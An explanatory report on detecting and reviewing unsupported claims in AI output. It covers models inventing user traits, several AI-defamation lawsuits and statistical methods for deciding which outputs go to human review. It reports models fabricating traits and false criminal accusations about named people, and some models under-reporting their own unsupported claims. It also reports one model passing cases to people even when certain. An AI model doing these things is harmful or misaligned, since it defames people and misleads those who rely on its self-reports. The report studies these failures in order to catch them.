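A correct inference about someone can still do harm by exposing them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts, each containing enough for a language model to infer one of eight attributes, such as income or relationship status. The participants did little better than chance at predicting which attribute the model could infer, and only 28% of their attempts to rewrite a text stopped the inference. People can therefore reveal a trait to a model without meaning to. If a chatbot infers that a user is gay and mentions it in a document that his family will read, the harm is worse if the inference is correct. A detector should flag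 any sensitive trait that the person hasn't disclosed, however likely it is to be true.

### How often models invent traits

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) introduced MirageBench, which measures how often models attribute unsupported traits to their users. It has 150 fictional users, each with 15 profile attributes. Fifty of the users fit common stereotypes, 50 defy them (one is a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights competitively), and 50 are neutral.

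The models saw only three facts about each user. One user, for example, had mentioned working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing and having a cat that knocked over his coffee. Twelve models then did six tasks for every user, such as choosing a birthday gift or writing a letter of recommendation. Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the support judge. It extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and gave each claim one of four labels:

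| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a revealed fact | A user who described a great climbing trip "enjoys rock climbing". |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | A user still watching anime at 4 a.m. "might be a night owl". |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group's supposed habits | A software engineer's apartment has "a modern and functional design". |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone who shares a "passion for adventure". |

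The main measure is the share of claims with either of the last two labels:

$$\text{over-inference rate} = \frac{\text{stereotype} + \text{fabricated}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

A lucky guess still counts as over-inference, because the judge assigned these labels from the three facts alone and used the full profile only to check accuracy separately.

The over-inference rate averaged 41.6% and ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (a preview version from May 2026) to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Only 24% to 31% of each model's claims were grounded. Counting the "reasonable" claims as unsupported too, as a strict reader might, would raise the average to about 74%. Stereotypes made up a quarter of the over-inference, and the rest was fabrication. The rate was 45% for users who fit stereotypes, 44% for neutral users and 37% for users who defied stereotypes, perhaps because their unusual facts gave the models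 fewer stereotypes to rely on.

To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims, 100 from each category, without seeing its verdicts. The annotator and the judge agreed on the exact label for 89.8% of the claims (kappa 0.863) and on whether a claim was over-inference for 95.0% (kappa 0.900). In most of the disagreements about over-inference, the annotator flagged a claim that the judge had not. If the annotator's corrections held for the whole set, the average over-inference rate would rise from 42% to about 46%. Because there was only one annotator, the check doesn't measure how much people would disagree with each other. The benchmark did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

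### Models that report few unsupported claims

After writing each answer, the model also labelled its own claims. The table compares these labels with the judge's verdicts for seven of the models. The last column measures how well a model's labels picked out its worse answers, those with an above-median rate according to the judge.

| Model | Rate it reported | Rate the judge found | AUROC for its own answers |
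|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 41% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 35% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 39% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58% | 43% | 81% |

Models that reported fewer unsupported claims in their own output tended to make more unsupported claims. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini labeled most of their own inferences reasonable, so their low figures reflect lenient labeling. Strictness might also make a model more careful as it writes. That would explain why the relationship is negative rather than absent, but the study didn't test this.

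The relationship is uncertain. The rank correlation across the 12 models is −0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to +0.06, and several of the models come from the same developer. Removing Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini from the published figures weakens the correlation to −0.33. A buyer can safely conclude that a low self-reported rate is not evidence that a model is careful, but the correlation is too uncertain to treat a low rate as evidence of carelessness.

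The reports are more useful within a single model. For eight of the 12 models, the AUROC was 75% or higher, so a company could use its own model's reports to choose which answers to check first. How the question is asked also matters. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain why, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The models can apparently separate evidence from guesswork fairly well when asked to, but they do so much less when writing a dating profile.

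### Tasks that invite invention

Results also varied greatly by task. The figures below pool all 12 models:

| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 8% | 40% | 48% |
| Name the user's main source of stress | 22% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26% | 10% | 29% | 39% |
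| Write a dating profile | 34% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40% | 9% | 18% | 27% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 27–59%, slightly wider than its own detailed results.

Two of these tasks arguably asked for invention. One prompt asked for a description of "what you think" an unseen apartment looks like, which no model can know, and the question about stress was worded in the same way. Without these two tasks, the overall rate would fall only from 42% to about 37%, so they account for little of the problem.

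The scoring is also strict in other tasks. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the answer mentions that they are planning a trip, the claim counts as fabricated because none of the three facts mentions travel. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their figures an upper bound for tasks that presuppose something about the user. The letter of recommendation is more serious. Its prompt asked the model to "make it convincing", and models invented achievements such as mentoring junior colleagues. Although the user invited this, an employer who reads the letter will take the achievements as fact.

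A detector should generally accept a guess that is labelled as a guess. It should accept "I picture a tidy flat with plants, though you haven't described it", which makes no firm claim about the flat, but flag "your flat is tidy". The label has to accompany the guess itself, and if another program later copies the guess without the label, the copy is an unsupported claim. The detector should flag even a labelled guess if it concerns a sensitive trait of a real person, because "my guess is that your colleague is gay" can start a rumour.

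A detector can ignore stories about invented characters because they make no claims about anyone, but if a real, named person commits a crime in a story, it needs to check that readers will recognise the story as fiction. European data protection law makes a similar distinction. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on how fictional or factual it appears.

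### Guesses that enter memory

Many chatbots now store notes about their users between conversations, and an unsupported trait in those notes can influence every later answer. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot on this with only two of the fictional users, over eight rounds of conversation. The average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's notes grew from 18.5 after the first round to 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4-nano had only 15 after the eighth round, because it replaced about 80% of its notes each round.

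These totals mean little by themselves, because they cover only two users and the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The handling of contradictions is more worrying. The prompt allowed deletion in those cases, but Sun and colleagues found none in which a model removed an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept a note about an "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

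Stored guesses can also mislead detectors. If a detector counts everything the system read as evidence, it will include the system's own notes, and a trait the model invented in one conversation will look well supported in later ones. The detector has to check such claims against the user's own messages. Sun and colleagues recommend tagging each note as stated by the user, inferred from a particular message or generated without evidence, which would make that check much easier.

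### Statements that a named person did something

James Keene, an author and, by his own account, a former FBI operative, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews about him. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the complaint, whose allegations no court has yet tested. The complaint alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview described Keene as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say this. A detector that opened the cited article would have caught the error.

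A September 2026 statement that described a ten-year sentence for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy" would be harder to catch. Keene denies in his complaint that he ever faced a weapons charge, so a detector would have to treat the drugs and the weapons as separate claims and look for a record of each. He also objects to "drug-dealing kingpin". Even a record of a drug conviction would not support that phrase, because "kingpin" implies a high rank as well as an offence.

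The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements its AI tools produced about him between August and October 2025. Judge Adams (2026) lists them all in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, including claims that he had a criminal conviction and took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the tools invented the statements and their sources, and Google does not contend that the statements are true.

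Nine of the 22 are at least partly reports of accusations, such as the claim that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Saying that someone was "accused of" something is a factual claim that a particular person made an accusation, and it needs a document that identifies who did so and when. A detector might treat "accused of" as a hedge because it is weaker than "guilty of", but the claim is still false if nobody accused him.

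### Defamation suits

American law makes defamation cases hard to win. A plaintiff has to show that a false and damaging statement reached someone else, and a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case. At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether success is possible, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed Starbuck. He alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google replied that he was relying on a tool he accuses of constant falsehood. Adams accepted the figure for now because it could be true, but it is very weak evidence.

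Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy should defeat the claim, and cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in May 2025. Adams left the question of warnings for later. The Georgia court had evidence that users saw OpenAI's warnings, and no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output would probably be false. A company can't plausibly claim that it had no way of knowing after someone has complained, and both Starbuck and Keene allege that they complained to Google. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's lawyers before any of the 22 statements appeared, and Keene alleges that he complained from May 2025 and received a private apology.

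Neither case has reached a final decision. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of Keene's suit to proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Starbuck settled an earlier, similar case against Meta, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for \$1.5 million in February 2026 but discontinued the case on 29 July.

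German courts have gone further by treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words, which makes Google liable for false claims in them. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently after confusing them with other companies. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision. By October a second German court had taken the same view of AI answers, according to Forrester.

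### The duty of accuracy

Data protection law offers another route, which requires no proof of malice. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty can apply even if only the person concerned saw the false statement.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, received a ChatGPT output falsely stating that he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. Ireland's regulator has since taken over the complaint and was still handling it in October 2026, according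 to Jansen.

ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system (Dawn, 2025). A model's weights contain no separate entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. The web search may be enough if the duty to correct the data covers only what users see, but OpenAI might have to retrain the model if the duty covers the model itself. noyb also argues that a small disclaimer about mistakes does not satisfy the duty.

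noyb released a screenshot of the accusation but not the whole conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether earlier messages influenced the answer. The technology site The Decoder tried five chatbots and could not reproduce the claim.

### The privacy cost of checking

Checking an identity claim can harm someone. A reviewer checking whether Anna Berg is Lutheran would have to search for information about her religion, which she may have kept private. The reviewer may also have to open a namesake's record to find out whether a conviction belongs to Berg or the namesake. Each search also reveals the person's name and the reviewer's suspicion to whoever runs the database.

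Reviewers may have to read the user's conversation as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats and that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting such data must tell users. Privacy also limits research. Wang and colleagues' survey of trait inference used synthetic texts, partly because collecting real conversations together with people's true attributes would have raised serious privacy concerns. MirageBench's users are fictional too, so neither study measures how often models are right about real people.

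A detector can avoid much of this problem by checking whether a claim has support instead of whether it is true. It can search the user's messages and the cited sources for the claim and, if it isn't there, delete it without further investigation. This is usually the best course for claims about religion, health and sexual orientation. When someone is about to act on a claim, for example by rejecting a job applicant over a supposed conviction, deleting it from the answer may come too late. Asking the applicant is then often the quickest and least intrusive check, and it lets them say if the record belongs to someone else.

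## Deciding which outputs to send for review

Chatbots can make sensitive claims much faster than people can check them. A review is worth doing if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost.

Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is overstated and $L$ the loss if someone acts on it. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. A review costs $c$ and prevents the loss with probability $r$, which leaves an expected total of $c + p(1-r)L$. The review is the cheaper option when

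$$c + p(1-r)L < pL, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p \times L \times r > c.$$

Suppose a review costs \$10, the loss would be \$2,000 and a review prevents 80% of such losses. Then the threshold is

$$p > \frac{10}{2000 \times 0.8} = 0.00625 = 0.625\%.$$

A claim is therefore worth reviewing if more than one in 160 claims like it are overstated. The threshold is low because the loss from an overstated claim is 200 times the cost of a review.

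The cost is the easiest of these numbers to find. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, calculates it by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay. The loss depends on how many people act on the claim. If only one reader in ten would act, the threshold rises to 6.25%, but if a search summary leads 50 people to act, it falls to 0.0125%.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they turned 0.5% of sound claims into equally harmful ones, the threshold in the example would double to about 1.2%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version of the rule that includes errors remaining after review. Under that version, no claim is worth sending to reviewers who are inaccurate or expensive enough.

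The hardest number to find is $p$. A detector's score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance of overstatement. To estimate the actual chance, someone has to label a sample of claims with similar scores and count how many are overstated.

### Why the model should not apply the rule itself

If a company lets a model decide when to ask for help, how often it asks can depend heavily on which model it is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Each model was given a statistic showing how accurate a prediction would be in that kind of case, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when the accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B the fitted figure was above 100%, so it would usually pass a case to a person even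 if it was certain to get it right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this figure.

The models in that test weren't told the penalties for errors and escalations, so none of these figures is wrong in itself, but each model has a default that its user can't see. In another test, an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation, so the best policy was to act only above 75% accuracy. GPT-5-mini followed that policy in 64.7% of cases by default and in 87.1% when it was told the penalties and reasoned for longer.

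Telling a model how bad each kind of mistake would be can also distort its estimate of $p$. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a change was sound, then used ordinary code to apply a threshold suited to wrong approvals being ten times as bad as needless rejections. All four did better when the prompt for the probability had treated the two mistakes as equally bad. The resulting policy was still of little use, since it approved at most 2.25% of the changes. But the comparison supports estimating $p$ first and accounting for the severity of each mistake afterwards in code.

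### When nobody can price the loss

The harm from falsely stating that a job applicant has a criminal conviction is hard to price, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $c$. A company can therefore ask how many reviews it would pay for to prevent one such error. If the answer is 200, the threshold is again 0.625%.

A rough ratio is often enough. *DATUM* (2026), which describes a system for spatial reasoning, varies the ratio from 1 to 200 and finds that the same method has the lowest overall loss over almost the whole range. A company can also start from a claim's probability and calculate how large the loss must be to justify a review. At $p = 1\%$, a \$10 review pays for itself if the loss is above \$1,250. Most people could agree that a wrong dose of insulin is worse than a \$1,250 loss without agreeing on how much worse.

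Organisations that refuse to weigh certain harms against money can instead set a maximum error rate for each kind of critical claim. Lonkar recommends separate limits for facts such as amounts and signs, because a good average can hide a high error rate on the facts that matter most. The people responsible should set the limits before they see any test results, or they may choose limits that the system already meets.

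### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 are wrong, an assumed error rate of 5%. The table applies the detection rates that Verma found for wrong page numbers in court opinions.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 36.5% | 60.6% |
| False positive rate | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Wrong citations flagged | 18 | 30 |
| Sound citations flagged | 39 | 332 |
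| All flags | 57 | 362 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 8% |
| Share of unflagged citations that are wrong | 3.4% | 3.1% |

GPT-4o catches 12 more wrong citations, but the firm has to review 305 more flags, about 25 for each extra error caught.

The effect of rarity is easiest to see in odds. Before any check, the odds that a citation is wrong are 50 to 950, or about 0.053. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate:

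$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

The ratio is 8.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.7 for GPT-4o. If 1% of the citations were wrong instead of 5%, the share of flags that are correct would fall to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for GPT-4o.

Scientific conferences face the same problem when they screen papers for invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 independent checkers on references with fabricated or altered details. If 2% of references were bad, about 16% of the flags from the most precise checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct, compared with less than 3% of the flags from the least precise.

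Review can be worth the money even when few flags are correct. With a loss of \$2,000, a citation is worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above 0.625%. A flagged citation with an 8% chance and an unflagged one with a 3% chance are both above that threshold, so the firm should check all 1,000 citations, and the detector doesn't affect the decision. With a \$10 review that prevents 80% of losses, Claude Opus 4.6's flags affect which citations to check only if the loss is between about \$39 and \$371. Below that range no citations are worth checking, and above it they all are. When losses are large, a detector is mainly useful for deciding what to check first if there isn't time to check everything.

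### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the rule that determines whether an output goes to review. Companies can use fixed rules, score thresholds, rankings or random samples, and each makes up for a weakness in the others.

A *fixed rule* sends every claim of a named kind to review, whatever its score. It might cover dose changes, legal deadlines and statements that a named person committed a crime. If a \$10 review would prevent 80% of losses of \$50,000, the threshold for review is a 0.025% chance of loss, and no detector discussed so far could show that a claim's risk is that low. But a fixed rule catches only the kinds of claims that someone thought to list, and it can miss those that the system tags wrongly.

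A *score threshold* sends every claim above a certain score to review, so it can catch dangers that nobody listed. But the number of reviews is unpredictable, and a change to the model could double it overnight without any increase in reviewers.

*Ranking* fits the work to a review budget, the share or number of outputs that people can check. Reviewers start with the highest-ranked claims and stop when their time runs out. In Wang's test on financial questions, reviewing the 20% of answers that a probe ranked as most suspicious caught 45% of one model's errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used AI to work out which courses of treatment 136 patients had received. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review about 45% of the patients when they were ranked by the paper's evidence-calibrated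 method, 62% when they were ranked by the model's stated confidence, and 82% when they were chosen at random.

Reviewing the claim most likely to be wrong may help less than reviewing one that is easier to correct. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by review value, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its impact and by how easily someone could fix it, divided by the cost of review. They compared this ranking with ranking by risk alone on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Almost all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong, but ranking by value selected about 102 errors that the evidence was enough to correct, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk.

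Ranking by value would be a poor way to find overstated claims, however. It left all 60 errors of scope unreviewed. Park and colleagues had given these errors a fixability of 0.09, compared with 1 for wrong numbers, because the evidence may show that a claim is too broad without showing how to reword it. Ranking by value also left 67% of the impact-weighted error unreviewed, compared with 55% when ranking by risk.

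Park and colleagues chose the fixability values by hand and describe them as assumptions. The values also do not account for a simple remedy, deleting the claim. If deletion raised the fixability of a scope error from 0.09 to 0.9, the error would rank above an equally likely wrong number, because Park and colleagues rated its impact twice as high. In the cost rule, $r$ should therefore be the chance that review prevents the loss by any means, including deletion.

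Of these triggers, only *random samples* are designed to find errors that the detector misses. Suppose the law firm uses Claude Opus 4.6, checks all 57 flags and finds 18 wrong citations. It then checks 100 of the 943 unflagged citations at random and finds 3 more. At that rate, the detector missed about 28 errors, and its recall is 18 out of 46, or 39%. This estimate is very rough, because 3 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. The number of missed errors could be between 6 and 80, and the recall between 18% and 75%.

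*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sampled flagged and unflagged records, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark. Finding 100 confirmed problems was still difficult, and the recall estimates had wide confidence intervals.

Sampling from several bands of scores can make better use of reviewers' time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes how to do this with a model's stated confidence. Reviewers check a random sample from each band, and the estimate of overall accuracy is the average of the bands' accuracies, weighted by band size. The estimate is valid even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated, because the method uses confidence only to sort outputs into bands.

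If reviewers find no errors in $n$ independent checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). Showing that the error rate among unflagged claims is below the 0.625% threshold would take about 480 checks with no errors, and Lonkar calculates that a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995. Claims from the same answer or template tend to be wrong together, so checking them provides less evidence than checking the same number of independent claims.

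### One policy for four subjects

Suppose a company's assistant makes 2,000 sensitive claims a week and its staff can review 300. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Fixed rules send 60 claims to review because they change a dose, state a legal deadline, recommend buying or selling an investment, or accuse a named person of a crime. The cost rule gives the thresholds for the rest:

| Subject | Cost of a review | Loss | Chance that review prevents it | Threshold for *p* | Clean checks needed |
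|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | \$10 | \$500 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 120 |
| Law | \$20 | \$500 | 0.8 | 5% | 60 |
| Finance | \$8 | \$100 | 0.8 | 10% | 30 |
| Identity | \$5 | \$1,000 | 0.5 | 1% | 300 |

A legal review takes the most work because a lawyer has to read the source. A financial review takes less because a program has already redone most of the arithmetic. An identity review takes little work because the reviewer can delete an unsupported trait without investigating it, but it prevents only half of the losses because reviewers can easily mistake one person's record for another's.

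This week 260 claims are above their thresholds. After setting aside 40 reviews for random samples and 60 for the fixed rules, the company has 200 left. It ranks the 260 claims by $pLr/c$, the loss prevented per dollar of review, which equals $p$ divided by the threshold. An identity claim with a 3% chance of being overstated scores 3, a financial claim at 25% scores 2.5, a health claim at 6% scores 2.4, and a legal claim at 10% scores 2.

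The 60 lowest-ranked claims are not reviewed. If the last claim reviewed scores 1.5, spending another \$10 on reviews would prevent nearly \$15 of losses, which is a reason to hire more reviewers. If the queue were short, reviewers should stop when the score falls to 1, even if they have time left.

The 40 random checks cover claims below the thresholds. The last column of the table gives the number of checks without an error needed, by the rule of three, to show that a subject's unflagged claims are, on average, below its threshold. The total is 510, or about 39 a week for three months, and more than half of the checks should go to identity claims. If reviewers find an error, the company will need a larger sample before it can trust the scores.

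### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A company may also want to know which claims it can safely release without review. *Selective prediction* lets a system answer only when its score is good enough, and otherwise makes it abstain or ask a person. Choosing the cut-off by eye guarantees nothing about the error rate, so Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a procedure that does. Applied to overstated claims, it would work as follows:

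1. Collect a calibration set of claims like those the system will meet. Score each one, and have people label whether it is overstated.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among released claims, and a short list of possible cut-offs, before looking at the labels.
3. For each cut-off, count the claims it would release and how many of those are overstated.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at each cut-off.
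5. Use the loosest cut-off whose bound is within the limit. If none passes, conclude that the limit is unattainable and release nothing automatically.

Suppose the calibration set has 2,000 claims, the limit is 5% and the company wants 95% confidence in the result:

| Cut-off | Claims released | Overstated | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.3% | Yes |
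| Medium | 1,200 | 36 | 3.0% | 4.2% | Yes |
| Loose | 1,600 | 72 | 4.5% | 5.7% | No |

The company would choose the medium cut-off and send the other 800 claims to review. The loose cut-off fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because the sample could, by chance, have a lower error rate than the full set of claims it was drawn from.

These bounds use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. Dong and Shinnou also give a simpler bound,

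$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ released claims are overstated, $K$ is the number of cut-offs tried and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong guarantee, here 5%. With this formula the medium cut-off has a bound of 7.1% and all three fail, so the exact method is worth the extra effort.

Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ corrects for trying many cut-offs, which makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. The paper's pseudocode omits this correction and tries every score in the calibration set, so anyone who copies it loses the guarantee that the paper proves. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that another method can exceed its promised error rate because of how it chooses a cut-off from the data, and proposes a correction.

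The guarantee covers the average error rate across all released claims. An average of 5% could combine 1% in finance with 20% in health, so each subject needs its own calibration set and limit.

### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal* methods can give a guarantee about a whole answer by deleting its doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted these methods to language models in 2024, according to *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026). *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program splits each calibration answer into claims and scores them, with higher scores for better-supported claims. For each answer, the program then finds the lowest cut-off above which every claim is correct.

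Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the company accepts a 10% chance that an answer will keep an incorrect claim. The program sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. In general, with $n$ answers and an accepted chance of $\alpha$, it uses the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If a new answer is like the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among theirs, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th. In that case, every claim the program keeps is correct. To apply the method to overstatement, people would label claims as overstated or not, instead of correct or incorrect.

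Deleting claims can make answers worse. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no errors, and Chen and colleagues found that strict limits often left answers empty or useless. In medicine, deletion could also make an answer more dangerous by removing a warning that scored badly.

Selective prediction and conformal methods both assume *exchangeability*: new cases resemble the calibration cases as closely as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. Chen and colleagues found that the conformal guarantee did not hold when the new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the source material included distracting passages. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) likewise warns that a cut-off chosen on one dataset may fail with another model or task.

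The outputs a model flags for review can change even when the company using it changes nothing. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references to papers from 2021–2023 and 76% of those to papers from 2024–2025, most likely because it didn't recognise work published after its training.

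A company can also violate the assumption by calibrating only on claims its reviewers have already checked. Most of those claims were reviewed because they looked suspicious, so they don't resemble the claims the system would release. The weekly random samples are much better calibration data, provided they also include some claims above the thresholds, weighted to match the normal mix. Reviewers can also use them to spot drift in the error rate, although with 40 claims a week they will quickly detect only large changes.

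### VERA-8B and the missing certificate

*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) combines several of these methods in a model that checks American companies' filings for nine kinds of audit risk, such as weak internal controls or doubt about whether the company can stay in business. The model, published in August 2026 and built on Llama 3.1 8B, must quote the filing exactly for each risk it reports.

A conformal step then produces a set of plausible verdicts for the filing, which can be "risk", "no risk" or both. The system accepts a "risk" verdict automatically only if it is the sole plausible one and the quotations pass a program's checks. It accepts "no risk" if that is the sole plausible verdict and the output is valid. Everything else goes to a person. The results on 310 test filings were:

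| Route | Filings | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "risk" | 76 | 5 |
| Automatic "no risk" | 182 | 0 |
| Human review | 52 | – |

The system therefore handled 258 filings (83.2%) automatically and got five of them wrong (1.94%). Liu and Chen report no errors among the "no risk" verdicts, so all five must be among the "risk" verdicts, where the error rate is 6.6%. Each of those verdicts had a quotation that passed the program's checks, so a genuine quotation did not guarantee a correct verdict.

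Liu and Chen did not certify the system as safe to use automatically, because the upper bound on its rate of wrongly accepted verdicts exceeded their limit. They don't give the limit, but the small size of the calibration set, 99 filings, may be enough to explain the failure. If about a quarter of those filings received an automatic "risk" verdict, as in the test, the true error rate could be nearly 12% even if all of those verdicts were correct.

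The 1.94% could also be misleading for ordinary use. About 30% of the test filings contained a risk, probably far more than an auditor would find in a random selection. If only 3% did, and the system's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, about half of its automatic "risk" verdicts would be wrong. The labels also came largely from the rulebook that guided the model's training, so the test measures agreement with that rulebook more directly than agreement with auditors. Withholding the certificate was the right decision. A company wanting to use the system would need to calibrate it on many more filings, chosen at random from those it receives.

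## What happens to a flagged output

A flag marks a claim as doubtful but doesn't correct it. Of the six possible next steps, sending the claim to a person is usually the slowest.

| Action | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing source | The claim is sound, but its citation covers only part of it | A second quotation that gives the 50% figure for high-intensity statins |
| Weaken or narrow the wording | The evidence supports a milder claim | "Magnesium helps people" becomes "magnesium may help older adults with insomnia" |
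| Ask the user | The answer depends on a fact that the user knows | Was the other side in your lawsuit a federal agency? |
| Withhold the claim | Nothing supports it | A guess at someone's religion |
| Send it to a stronger model | The evidence is available but hard to read | Whether a long judgment supports a statement of law |
| Send it to a person | A mistake could do serious harm, or the decision needs professional judgement | A change to a dose of insulin |

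It makes sense to look for a missing source first, because many flagged claims turn out to have a source. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) separates claims that conflict with their records ("drifted") from claims whose records are missing ("unverifiable"). In the paper's audit of its own automated research system, XCIENTIST, 29 of 362 checks failed, 26 of them because records were missing. Softening all of those claims would probably have weakened some that needed only a citation. If the evidence is found but is weaker than the claim, the system can repair the work or limit the conclusion.

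Softening a claim helps only if the evidence supports the softer version. "A bowl of beetroot soup a day may replace blood pressure tablets" is still unsupported, and could lead someone to stop treatment despite the "may". The claim has to be removed, but deleting it silently could leave an answer that looks complete. It is safer to add, "I found no evidence that the soup can replace your tablets, so keep taking them." A program should then check the new wording, since rewriting can introduce errors.

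### Why a general disclaimer is not a repair

If a chatbot displayed "AI can make mistakes" below every answer, the claim that magnesium helps people fall asleep faster would still have a gap of 3, because the disclaimer changes neither the claim's wording nor its evidence. Softening and narrowing the claim would close the gap.

A general disclaimer doesn't tell readers which claims to doubt, so anyone who takes it seriously has to check everything. The disclaimers that the FCA requested for financial advice have the same problem. A note on one claim, such as "this trial included only 48 older adults with insomnia", tells the reader what to doubt and why. A general disclaimer may still teach new users that chatbots make mistakes, but that doesn't justify releasing a flagged claim.

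### Asking a stronger model first

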